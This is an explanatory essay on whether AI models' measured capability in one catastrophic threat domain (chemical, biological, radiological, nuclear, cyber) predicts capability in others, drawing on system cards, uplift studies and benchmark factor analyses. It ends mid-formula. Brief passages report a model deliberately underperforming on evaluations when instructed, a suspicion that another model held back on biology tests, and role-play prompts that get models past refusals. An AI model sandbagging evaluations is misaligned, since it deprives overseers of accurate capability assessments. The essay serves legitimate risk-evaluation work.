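# Does an AI model's capability in one catastrophic threat domain predict its capability in others?

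## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, test whether their models could help someone cause mass harm. The threats of most concern are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Cross-domain prediction means trying to infer a model's capability in one of these areas from its measured capability in another.

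OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of that model, reports the model's score on 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and offers four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that supplied the questions, had recruited 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%.

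Does a model's ability to help with a biological weapon predict its ability to help with a chemical weapon, with radioactive material or with a break-in on a company's network? OpenAI already draws one such inference. It rates biology and chemistry as a single category and uses biological tests as indicators for the whole category, putting them first because biological threats are potentially more severe. It tests cyber capability separately and rated it Critical, the top level, while it rated biology and chemistry High, one level lower. It has no separate rating for radiological or nuclear weapons.

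### The five threat domains

A threat domain is a class of catastrophic misuse that evaluators assess as a unit.

Chemical weapons use toxic substances to injure or kill; nerve agents are the best-known example. An attacker needs starting materials, skill in synthesis, and a way to handle and release the product.

Biological weapons use organisms such as viruses and bacteria, or the toxins that organisms produce. Some of these agents spread from person to person, so a small release could grow into an epidemic. Much of the difficulty in making these weapons is the hands-on laboratory work with living material.

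Radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The attacker's main problem is obtaining the material. More of the harm would probably come from contamination and disruption than from immediate deaths.

Nuclear weapons release energy through a chain reaction in enriched uranium or plutonium. AI cannot give an ordinary user enriched uranium, precision manufacturing or specialised facilities, as Carter Musheno points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington policy institute. AI may still help a state that already has some of these.

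Cyberattacks break into, manipulate or disable computer systems. They can take place entirely online, so a model can carry out steps itself, whereas in the other domains it mostly advises. OpenAI places a model at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

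### How evaluators measure a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests which harmful tasks a model could carry out, or help a person carry out, regardless of whether it would agree to do so in use. CSIS adds that an impressive skill counts as dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a particular actor. The four main methods of assessing dangerous capability measure different things.

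Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on 408 four-option chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. WMDP is a proxy benchmark, meaning that it covers knowledge close to the dangerous material and leaves out what its makers considered too sensitive to publish. Beam answered 62.4% of these questions correctly. It scored 52% on 107 text-only virology questions, on which experts scored 21.1%. The higher chemistry score does not show that Beam is better at chemistry than at virology, because the chemistry questions are easier to guess. Random guessing earns 25% on the chemistry set. The virology questions ask for the exact set of true statements, and a blind guess has about a 1-in-16 chance of being right with four statements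 and about 1 in 1,000 with ten.

Agent tasks give the model tools and let it work through many steps towards a result that evaluators can check. Reflection ran 50 cyber challenges on isolated machines, allowing up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and counted a challenge as solved only if the model recovered a hidden piece of text. The two strongest models in its comparison solved 31. These tasks are closer to real operations than questions are, but the score depends partly on the software that connects the model to its tools. Reflection concedes that better software could raise Beam's result materially. The form of the test matters even within one domain, as Beam ranked first of 13 models on questions about human pathogens but eleventh on a DNA-design task with tools.

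In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model in open-ended sessions and judge how far its help would take an attacker. They can follow up on a promising answer, unlike a test with fixed questions, but their verdicts are harder to compare. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that two leading experts found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra weak overall at devising biological threats, while an outside evaluation by Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology.

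Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available tools, so uplift studies measure people's performance. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial had so few participants and so many zeros that it could hardly have detected a modest effect, and it included no laboratory work.

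### Capability and willingness

A model may be able to answer a question and still decline. Developers add safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters and monitoring, to limit what a capable model will do for its users. A refusal rate measures those safeguards and doesn't show what the model could do without them.

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates, which readers could easily mistake for a comparison of capabilities. The team, from the AI-security vendor Enkrypt AI, wrote 200 harmful prompts, 50 for each CBRN class, and added 180 from an existing benchmark. They gave ten commercial models three versions of every prompt: a direct request, disguised text, and a nested role-play meant to get round refusals. Two raters judged each response safe or unsafe, and the attack success rate is the share judged unsafe.

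On the team's own prompts, the median rate of unsafe responses across models was 33.8% for direct requests, 51.5% for disguised ones and 86.0% for the role-play. Claude Opus 4's rate was as low as 2% under one type of attack, and Mistral Small's was as high as 96%. By domain, the medians were 71.3% for chemical, 65.7% for biological, 58.2% for radiological and 55.1% for nuclear content.

The last four figures, highest for chemistry and lowest for nuclear weapons, do not rank what models know about each domain. GPT-4.1's figure rose from 27% under direct requests to 84% under role-play, though its knowledge was the same in both conditions. The differences between domains may reflect stricter refusal training on nuclear topics, or differences between the prompts, as easily as differences in knowledge. An unsafe response may also be incorrect. Kumar and colleagues interpret the spread between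 models as a difference in safety work, at comparable levels of capability.

The same caution applies to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in attacks on AI models. Its chemical and biological scores give the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scores only 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological, yet OpenAI rates its capability in both domains High. Similarly, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, the second-highest share among 13 models, but still came first on the pathogen questions.

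The clearest example of the difference between what a model can do and what it will answer is a pair of products with the same weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind-6, a version for approved biology laboratories, from GPT-6 Astra without further training and changed only what it will answer and who may use it. On a test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and scored 78.3%. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and scored 63.3%, so the difference in refusals accounts for 15 points of apparent capability.

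OpenAI tries to correct for this by also counting every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound. On this test, the bound is 90% for GPT-6 Astra and 85% for GPT-Rosalind-6. Since the weights are the same, the true level is probably between 78.3% and 85%. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on the test is 80%, which falls inside that range, so even here, whether the models reach it is less certain than either raw score suggests.

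Evaluators can also remove safeguards before they test. For some biological tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse. OpenAI also switched off its biological content filters for the tests of an earlier model in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Even after these steps, a model could underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do so on WMDP questions, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. Evaluators who compare domains must treat refusals the same way in both. If a developer trains stricter refusals in biology than in chemistry, the raw scores will differ even if the capabilities are the same.

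### Four senses of "predicts"

The claim that biology results predict cyber results could mean at least four things. It could mean that models rank in the same order in both domains, that a model's level in one domain gives its level in the other, or that a gain in one comes with a gain in the other. It could also mean that crossing a capability threshold in one domain implies crossing the threshold in the other. Developers set these thresholds to mark the level at which stronger safeguards are required.

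The figures below are invented. Four models each have an older and a newer version, scores run from 0 to 100, and the threshold is 50 in both domains.

| Model | Biology, older | Biology, newer | Cyber, older | Cyber, newer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | 38 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 54 | 60 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 56 | 62 | 45 | 45 |
| D | 75 | 84 | 70 | 70 |

In both generations, the ranking is the same in biology and cyber, with D first, followed by C, B and A. But biology scores don't reliably predict cyber scores. Among the older versions, B and C are two points apart in biology and 27 apart in cyber, so for a new model that scores 55 in biology, the best guess would be a cyber score anywhere from 18 to 45. Gains in biology don't predict gains in cyber either, since every newer version improved in biology and none improved in cyber. B and C also pass the threshold in biology but not in cyber.

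The threshold inference can also hold when the ranking fails, as it would if two models both scored above 50 in both domains but the order of their scores reversed from one domain to the other. Only a rule that predicted each model's exact level would settle both the ranking and which side of the threshold each model is on.

Which sense matters depends on the decision. Correlations across models mostly bear on how models rank against one another. A general factor, a single statistical dimension behind scores on many tests, could produce a strong correlation without guaranteeing anything about thresholds. A developer that wants to skip a chemistry evaluation needs the threshold sense, which depends on where policy sets the thresholds as well as on the model. For example, OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry concerns meaningful help to novices with known threats, whereas its Critical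 level in cyber concerns attacks that the model can carry out alone.

Two capabilities may improve together from one release to the next because the developer trained the model on both. Transfer is the stronger, causal case, in which training that improves a model in one domain also improves it in the other. Gains can also diverge. On thezvi's reading of OpenAI's results, GPT-6.2 Astra slipped slightly on the tests for High biological capability and improved moderately in cyber. He suspects that the model held back on the biology tests. If so, the divergence partly reflects willingness rather than capability.

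### Facts, reasoning and tacit knowledge

"Capability" also covers several kinds of competence, which may not carry over between domains equally well. Factual knowledge is information that a textbook or database can hold, such as the properties of a compound. Reasoning is working out an answer that wasn't given, for instance which step caused an experiment to fail. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, like recognizing a healthy cell culture by its look or knowing how firmly to mix a sample.

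OpenAI hypothesizes that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in the laboratory are among the main bottlenecks for a novice. On two troubleshooting tests in the same domain, GPT-6 Astra scored below an expert baseline on one and above an expert baseline on the other. The first test has 108 questions that introduce serious errors into published laboratory procedures and require the model to explain the fix. The model scored 41.36%, below the 54% that marks the 80th percentile of experts. The second has 156 questions on 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own practice and that are not available online. The model scored 48.44%, above the experts' 36.4%.

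Written tests can measure only part of tacit knowledge. An expert who turns a trick of the trade into a multiple-choice question has already put it into words, so the test misses practical skills that experts can't describe. Facts about viruses seem unlikely to help much with a network intrusion. A general ability to diagnose failures might help with both virology and intrusions, but that has to be tested empirically.

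### Why a substitute would be useful

Good evaluations need scarce expertise, so developers put the most effort into the domains that concern them most. The human baselines for OpenAI's two troubleshooting sets required 19 and 12 scientists with doctorates, and Reflection AI needed two outside influenza specialists to help build the marking scheme for its 20-person uplift trial. For biology, Reflection AI reports four knowledge tests, two agent tasks, a refusal test and the uplift trial. For chemistry, it describes only one capability benchmark, the WMDP set, which it supplements with an outside assessment. It has no radiological or nuclear category.

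A sound inference from a model's capability in biology would fill some of these gaps with little effort, but a wrong one would leave a dangerous model without safeguards or restrict a harmless one. Evaluators are most tempted to infer capability in nuclear weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is classified and most of them could not write the test questions or grade the answers.

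## What the different threats have in common and where they differ

An evaluator who cannot write a test of a model's nuclear weapons capability can still use task analysis to compare what it takes to make nuclear and biological weapons. The analyst divides each kind of attack into stages and identifies the main obstacle at each one. If two threats share the same obstacles, a model that helps people overcome them in one domain should also help in the other. Task analysis takes few resources because it needs no scores from models, but its conclusions depend on how well the analyst understands the attack.

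### Five stages and their obstacles

Five broad stages are enough to compare the threats: planning, acquiring material, production, delivery and evading detection. The main obstacle at a stage may be a lack of general reasoning, specialist knowledge, tacit skill or access to materials and equipment. The table gives rough judgements for a small group without state support. For cyberattacks, "material" means computers and software, and "production" means building the tools for the attack.

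| Stage | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, knowledge | Reasoning |
| Acquiring material | Access | Access | Access | Access | Minor obstacle |
| Production | Knowledge, tacit skill | Tacit skill | Minor obstacle | Knowledge, tacit skill, access | Knowledge, reasoning |
| Delivery | Knowledge, tacit skill | Knowledge, tacit skill | Knowledge | Knowledge, access | Knowledge, reasoning |
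| Evading detection | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning, knowledge | Reasoning, knowledge | Knowledge |

The domains are most alike in planning. Any large project needs someone to divide the work, put the tasks in order and notice what is missing, so a model that does this well in one domain probably does it well in all five. Planning may also be the least useful kind of help. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, judged that a language model adds little when it only lists the steps of a production process and what they require, because that information is probably already in books and online.

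The domains differ most in how hard it is to acquire the necessary materials. A cyberattack needs little that an ordinary buyer can't get, whereas someone who wants enriched uranium faces guards, inspectors and export controls, which better reasoning doesn't remove. According to the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models*, large language models are more likely to help terrorists with chemical and biological agents than with nuclear or radiological ones, because nuclear technology is intricate and radiological material is hard to acquire. A more capable model could weaken the first obstacle by making the technology easier to understand, but it couldn't supply radioactive material.

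The threats differ almost as much in how the weapon is produced. A nuclear programme runs from mining uranium through enrichment to manufacturing the weapon, and Stewart describes each step as unique and requiring considerable scientific and engineering know-how. A radiological weapon uses harmful material that already exists, so there is comparatively little to produce. Biological and chemical weapons both require practical laboratory skill. A laboratory worker may wait days to learn that an experiment failed, and a model receives only what the worker describes or photographs. Cyberattacks use software, which a model can run itself, reading the error message and trying again within minutes.

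Even within one domain, ability at one stage may not predict ability at the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues modified a drug-discovery AI model and obtained designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in less than six hours. The experiment showed that the model could propose molecules, but didn't test whether anyone could make them.

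Knowledge of how substances disperse is relevant to delivering chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Delivering a cyberattack takes quite different knowledge, of how to get past a particular network's defences. Evading detection requires discretion in every domain, but different people are watching. Network administrators search computer logs for intruders, while governments and inspectors look for nuclear facilities, which are large and hard to hide.

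Tests that score these stages from written plans may make the domains look more alike than they are. In Meta's tests of its Llama 3 models, described by Raman and colleagues, teams wrote fictitious plans for a chemical or biological attack, some with internet access alone and some with a Llama 3 model as well. Experts scored each plan across four stages of an attack, on measures such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. Because they scored only plans, a model that plans and writes well could raise the scores for later stages without helping anyone carry them out. Raman and colleagues also report that, as of 2023, models fell short when evaluators combined knowledge tests with tasks measuring operational feasibility. Those models are now several generations old, but the distinction between writing a plan and carrying it out still applies.

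### Kinds of help

Stewart, who works on nonproliferation at the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center, had earlier divided CBRN production by the kind of help a language model could give: brainstorming a process, giving technical assistance when something goes wrong, writing code that simulates a step, designing a part, and sending the design to a manufacturer. In February 2024 he thought models could already diagnose faults from text logs, and he expected them to work from images and video soon. He thought they could not produce functional engineering designs, and so could not order parts made from their own designs. Some of this is now out of date. For example, the virology questions that SecureBio supplies to OpenAI now include images.

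The same kind of help from a model could matter much more in some domains than in others. Stewart's examples of simulation are missile flight, the airflow around hypersonic missiles and the movement of neutrons in a reactor. Where a weapon's design depends on such calculations, skill at writing scientific code could carry over from one weapons programme to another. Some of that skill is general programming ability, which a cyberattack also requires. Coding skill would help much less with keeping a cell culture alive. Troubleshooting skill seems more general, though diagnosing a badly machined metal part takes different background knowledge from diagnosing a dying culture.

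Stewart called for examining each technology separately because the production processes differ so much, and he didn't think one framework could cover them all. He also left open whether language models can hold and pass on tacit knowledge.

### Should chemistry and biology count as one domain?

Biology and chemistry overlap more than any other two domains, so if task analysis supports any inference between domains, it should support the one OpenAI makes when it rates these two together. Chemists and biologists share laboratory methods such as microscopy, mass spectrometry and sample preparation. Toxins, drugs and agricultural chemicals lie on the boundary between the two fields. Many of the facts an evaluator might ask for, such as a substance's toxicity or volatility, are in structured databases, and looking them up is much the same task in either field. Both fields also depend on data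 that aren't text, such as spectra and microscope images, so a model that interprets such data badly would be weak in both.

The first reason to separate chemical and biological threats is that a pathogen can multiply after its release, whereas the amount of a chemical that an attacker produces and releases limits the harm it can do. Scaling up production therefore matters much more for chemicals, even those that are dangerous in tiny doses, than for contagious pathogens. Running an industrial process is a different task from making a few milligrams in a laboratory, and someone writing a test about pathogens has little reason to cover how to get from one to the other.

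Deciding what to test is also harder in chemistry than in biology. Evaluators can organise many biological tests around a pathogen, a strain or a toxin. A chemical's danger depends not only on the molecule but also on the starting materials, the reaction, the conditions, the scale and how people are exposed to the product, and changing any one of these can greatly alter the risk. A set of questions about 500 dangerous chemicals would test whether a model recognises them, but would reveal little about whether it could troubleshoot a failed reaction or improve a process. On this view, evaluators should build chemistry tests around tasks more than around named substances.

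Staffing could make the problem worse. If biologists write most of the tests for a combined category, the tests may concentrate on pathogens and miss problems that only a chemist would think of. Reflection AI's assessment of Beam was lopsided in this way, with only one chemistry benchmark. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Author Interview* about AI and chemical weapons, Stendall calls for comprehensive evaluations before models are released and regulation of AI agents that carry out chemistry tasks.

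One objection to putting more effort into chemistry is that a pandemic could kill people all over the world, while chemical weapons offer no obvious way to do comparable damage, so evaluators with limited time should put biology first. Supporters of separate chemistry tests can accept this priority. Chemical attacks could still do serious harm on a smaller scale, including targeted killings, and even determined groups have been held back by practical laboratory problems of a kind that a model might help solve.

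The objection and OpenAI's reason for putting biological tests first may both justify that order, but neither makes a biology result more informative about chemistry. The shared methods are a better reason to infer chemistry capability from biology results, but only for some tasks. A strong biology result is reasonable evidence that a model can look up chemical facts or interpret a mass spectrum, but weak evidence that it can help someone scale up a reaction.

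### A simple model of a multi-stage attack

How much difference can one unshared stage make? Suppose that a person attempts an attack with a model's help. Let *g* be the ability that serves in every domain, *s* the additional ability specific to one stage in one domain, and *d* the difficulty of that stage. A standard way to turn these into a probability of success at the stage is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + s − d)))

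where exp is the exponential function. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It approaches 100% as ability pulls ahead and 0% as it falls behind. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so with five stages the probability for the whole attack is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance of success at that stage once the earlier stages have succeeded.

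Two hypothetical threats, X and Y, share four of their five stages. A model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 2 at every stage except Y's unshared one, where it falls short by 3. A newer model raises the shared ability *g* by 1.

| Threat and model | Each of the four shared stages | Remaining stage | Whole attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| X, older model | 88% | 88% | 53% |
| Y, older model | 88% | 5% | 3% |
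| X, newer model | 95% | 95% | 78% |
| Y, newer model | 95% | 12% | 10% |

With the older model, an attempt at X succeeds more than half the time and an attempt at Y about once in 35 tries, although the two threats share four stages. The newer model improves the chances in both. A comparison of only the two models would therefore show the same ranking for X and Y, with gains in both, but the success rates for the two threats remain far apart. Under a policy threshold of 50%, X would have crossed it with the older model, while Y would cross it only after *g* had risen by about 3 from its original level.

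Threat X grows more in percentage points, gaining 25 compared with 7 for threat Y. But Y grows more in proportion to where it started, more than tripling while X rises by about half.

Specific ability can also increase capability in one domain without affecting results in the other. If a developer trained a model on specialised material and raised *s* by 5 at Y's hardest stage, Y would rise from 3% to 53%. Every result for X would stay the same, so no test in X could detect the increase.

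Access to material is different because a model's advice may not affect it at all. Suppose Y's hardest stage is obtaining something that no model can provide, and the chance of success at that stage stays at 0.1% however capable the model becomes. The chance of completing every stage can't be higher than the chance of completing the hardest one, so Y's overall chance of success can't exceed 0.1%. A state that already has the material doesn't face this obstacle, so shared ability matters again. The same model could therefore pose a very different nuclear risk when a terrorist group uses it than when a government does.

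This affects how policymakers should interpret thresholds, because crossing the same threshold in two domains need not mean that the danger is similar. Raman and colleagues propose treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an adversary's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of a CBRN attack. In the original example, such a rise at Y's hardest stage would increase the whole attack's chance of success from 3% to about 18%. If missing material kept that chance below 0.1%, the same rise at another stage would make almost no difference. Both cases would cross the proposed threshold, which may be acceptable to Raman and colleagues because they want thresholds that err on the side of safety.

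This simple model assumes that general ability can make up for missing specialist knowledge within a stage, but reasoning can't always recover a fact that nobody has published. The model also leaves out that attackers can retry a failed stage, choose an easier target or recruit someone with the missing skill, any of which could narrow the gap between X and Y.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

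To apply this kind of analysis to real tasks, evaluators need a way to measure what each task requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed one called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on each scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. A question's levels form its demand profile. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus.

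The team ran 15 language models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, judged on questions where no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands gives a rough forecast of whether it will succeed. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model should fail, because its second ability is two levels too low. In this forecast, a surplus on one scale doesn't make up for a shortage on another, whereas general and specific ability can offset each other in the simple model.

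For finer forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each language model. It takes a question's 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and estimates the chance that the model will answer correctly. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher estimate to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

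The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks withheld from training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks withheld from training. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on unfamiliar benchmarks. Demand profiles therefore predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the wording of questions does, though at 0.75 the predictor still puts one in four pairs in the wrong order.

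Performance dropped most for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The score for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The o1 figures are probably the better guide to today's leading models, which also reason at length.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article for a general audience, says its method predicts with about 88% accuracy how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks. This figure appears to come from the two models' AUROC scores on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. If so, it overstates how well the method does on unfamiliar tasks, and it isn't the share of answers the method forecasts correctly.

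The ability profiles also suggest why progress in one threat domain might not spread to others. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while reasoning models have an advantage in logic and quantitative problems. A new model that is better only at reasoning could help in any domain at every stage where reasoning is the obstacle, but make little difference where specialist knowledge is missing.

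Benchmark labels can hide these differences. The ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their questions demand, and none scored above 40% on how well the two matched. Models' scores on a chemistry test and a biology test could correlate closely because both tests require careful reading and arithmetic. Scores also depend on a test's difficulty. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one.

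### What ADeLe would need for weapons-related tasks

ADeLe puts physics, chemistry, biology and several other subjects on a single scale for natural-science knowledge. A question about viruses and a question about chemical synthesis can therefore have identical profiles, and the method would then predict the same chance of success on both. Using it to decide whether biology results predict chemistry results would partly assume the answer. The ADeLe Team defends choosing scales in advance because statistical searches for underlying abilities have given conflicting results. To apply that approach to this question, evaluators would need separate scales for fields such as virology, synthetic chemistry and nuclear engineering.

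The range of tasks would also have to grow. ADeLe covers only text, and none of its scales measures manual skill. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several valid answers because automatic graders handle them unreliably. That would rule out writing an operational plan, which is long and can be done in several valid ways. Their set also has very few good questions at the highest demand level, and the best models still succeeded fairly often there, so it provides little evidence for forecasting performance on much harder tasks. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that far more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version.

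Rating the tasks would also be difficult. The researchers discarded 0.9% of questions because GPT-4o gave no usable rating, sometimes after OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged the question. The share would probably be much higher for weapons questions, so evaluators would need an unfiltered model on a secure system and specialists with security clearance to check its ratings. Even in ordinary academic subjects, the five researchers who rated the sample sometimes lacked the knowledge to judge difficult questions.

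Refusals would also complicate the forecasts, because a predictor trained only on right and wrong answers can't distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends measurement to propensities, or what models tend to do, and uses ADeLe's demand profiles to help predict risk before a model answers. A predictor for weapons tasks would need to forecast separately whether a model can do a task and whether it will.

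ADeLe also forecasts answers to single questions, whereas an attack depends on what a person does with many answers over several stages. Evaluators would need a forecast for each stage and evidence of how much correct advice improves what people achieve. To check these forecasts, they would also need real results on weapons-related tasks in every domain. They have the fewest such results in the nuclear domain, where a substitute for testing would be most useful.

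## Correlations among general benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues chose their 18 scales before they looked at any scores. In the older approach, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and work out statistically how many separate abilities could account for them. If a single ability accounts for most of the differences between models, models that do well in biology should also do well in chemistry and cyber. The benchmarks in this research are mostly public tests of mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, so they provide only indirect evidence about the threat domains, but some of the studies cover hundreds or thousands of models.

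### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Because some benchmarks are harder than others, the analyst first standardises the scores in each column. This means subtracting the benchmark's average from each score and dividing the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A standardised score of 1 means the model scored one standard deviation above average.

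The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. A correlation is the average product of the models' standardised scores on the two benchmarks. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship. A rank correlation uses the models' ranks instead of their scores, so it measures only how similarly the two benchmarks order the models.

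A grid of all these correlations is called a correlation matrix. When every correlation in the matrix is positive, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. In 1904, Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's scores on mental tests and proposed that a single general intelligence explained it.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. That sum is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the variance it captures, counted so that each benchmark contributes 1 to the total. Suppose that there are three benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.73. The first component then weights all three equally, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 2 × 0.73 = 2.46. The total is 3, so the first component captures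 82% of the variance, and the other two capture 9% each. For *K* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Even a table of random numbers has a first component with an eigenvalue above 1, because some columns correlate by chance. Parallel analysis corrects for this by shuffling each column separately, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks, and recalculating the eigenvalues thousands of times. A component counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this test to 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 4.50, above the cutoff of 2.06 set at the 95th percentile of shuffled results. The second was 0.35, below its cutoff of 1.48, so only one component was distinguishable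 from chance.

Factor analysis is a close relative that treats each score as partly shared and partly unique:

score on benchmark b = λ_b × F + u_b

*F* is the model's level on the shared factor, and λ_b is the benchmark's loading, or how strongly its scores depend on that factor. The residual, *u_b*, is whatever the factor doesn't explain, including measurement error and any skill specific to that benchmark. A model's unexpected strength in a threat domain, such as virology or network intrusion, would appear in this residual. If one factor is enough to explain the correlations among benchmarks, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings.

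### From three factors to one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a procedure that balances fit against simplicity, they identified three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (how well a model predicts the next piece of text). Together, these factors explained 82% of the variance. No separate knowledge factor appeared. Of the three tasks the team had labelled as domain knowledge tests, two grouped with comprehension and one with reasoning.

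A sample of 29 is small for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted poorly. It scored 0.70 on a standard fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9. The factors were also correlated with each other, at 0.22 to 0.51, so AI models that were strong in one tended to be stronger in the others.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from a public repository, many of them near copies of one another, and cut the list to 591. They found that scores on 12 tests all correlated positively (a positive manifold). They also found a general factor and a smaller factor that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. Krakauer estimates that the general factor accounts for about 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people.

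*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Krakauer's first component explained 90% of the variance, but across only five benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the AI research institute Epoch AI, applied principal component analysis to a larger and more varied collection that includes tests of computer use, video understanding and game playing. The first component explained about half the variance.

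The share of variance that the general factor explains depends heavily on which benchmarks and models are included, and adding more unusual tests tends to lower it. This share is also easy to mistake for accuracy. If the factor explains 75% of the variance, a benchmark's typical loading on it is about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75), and two benchmarks with that loading correlate at 0.75. Reporting a factor this strong therefore adds little to saying that benchmarks typically correlate at about 0.75.

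### Epoch's correlations and its capability index

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, using only benchmarks that had at least five tested models in common with each of the others. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Epoch AI's write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in the summary and 15 in the description of the method. The summary gives a correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, but the description swaps these figures. The summary's version is more plausible, because related tests usually agree more closely. In both versions the figures differ by only 0.11, so a coding test predicts a model's rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts the model's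 rank on another coding test.

These are medians over many pairs, some of which may be based on very few models. A correlation of 0.73 measured on five models is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.98.

The agreement between benchmarks is Epoch's reason for combining them in a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. According to Epoch AI, the index draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model gets a higher value if it does better on harder ones. The technical details are in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Epoch wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind. The index assumes that a model's score follows a logistic curve, the same kind of curve as in the simple model of an attack:

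score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

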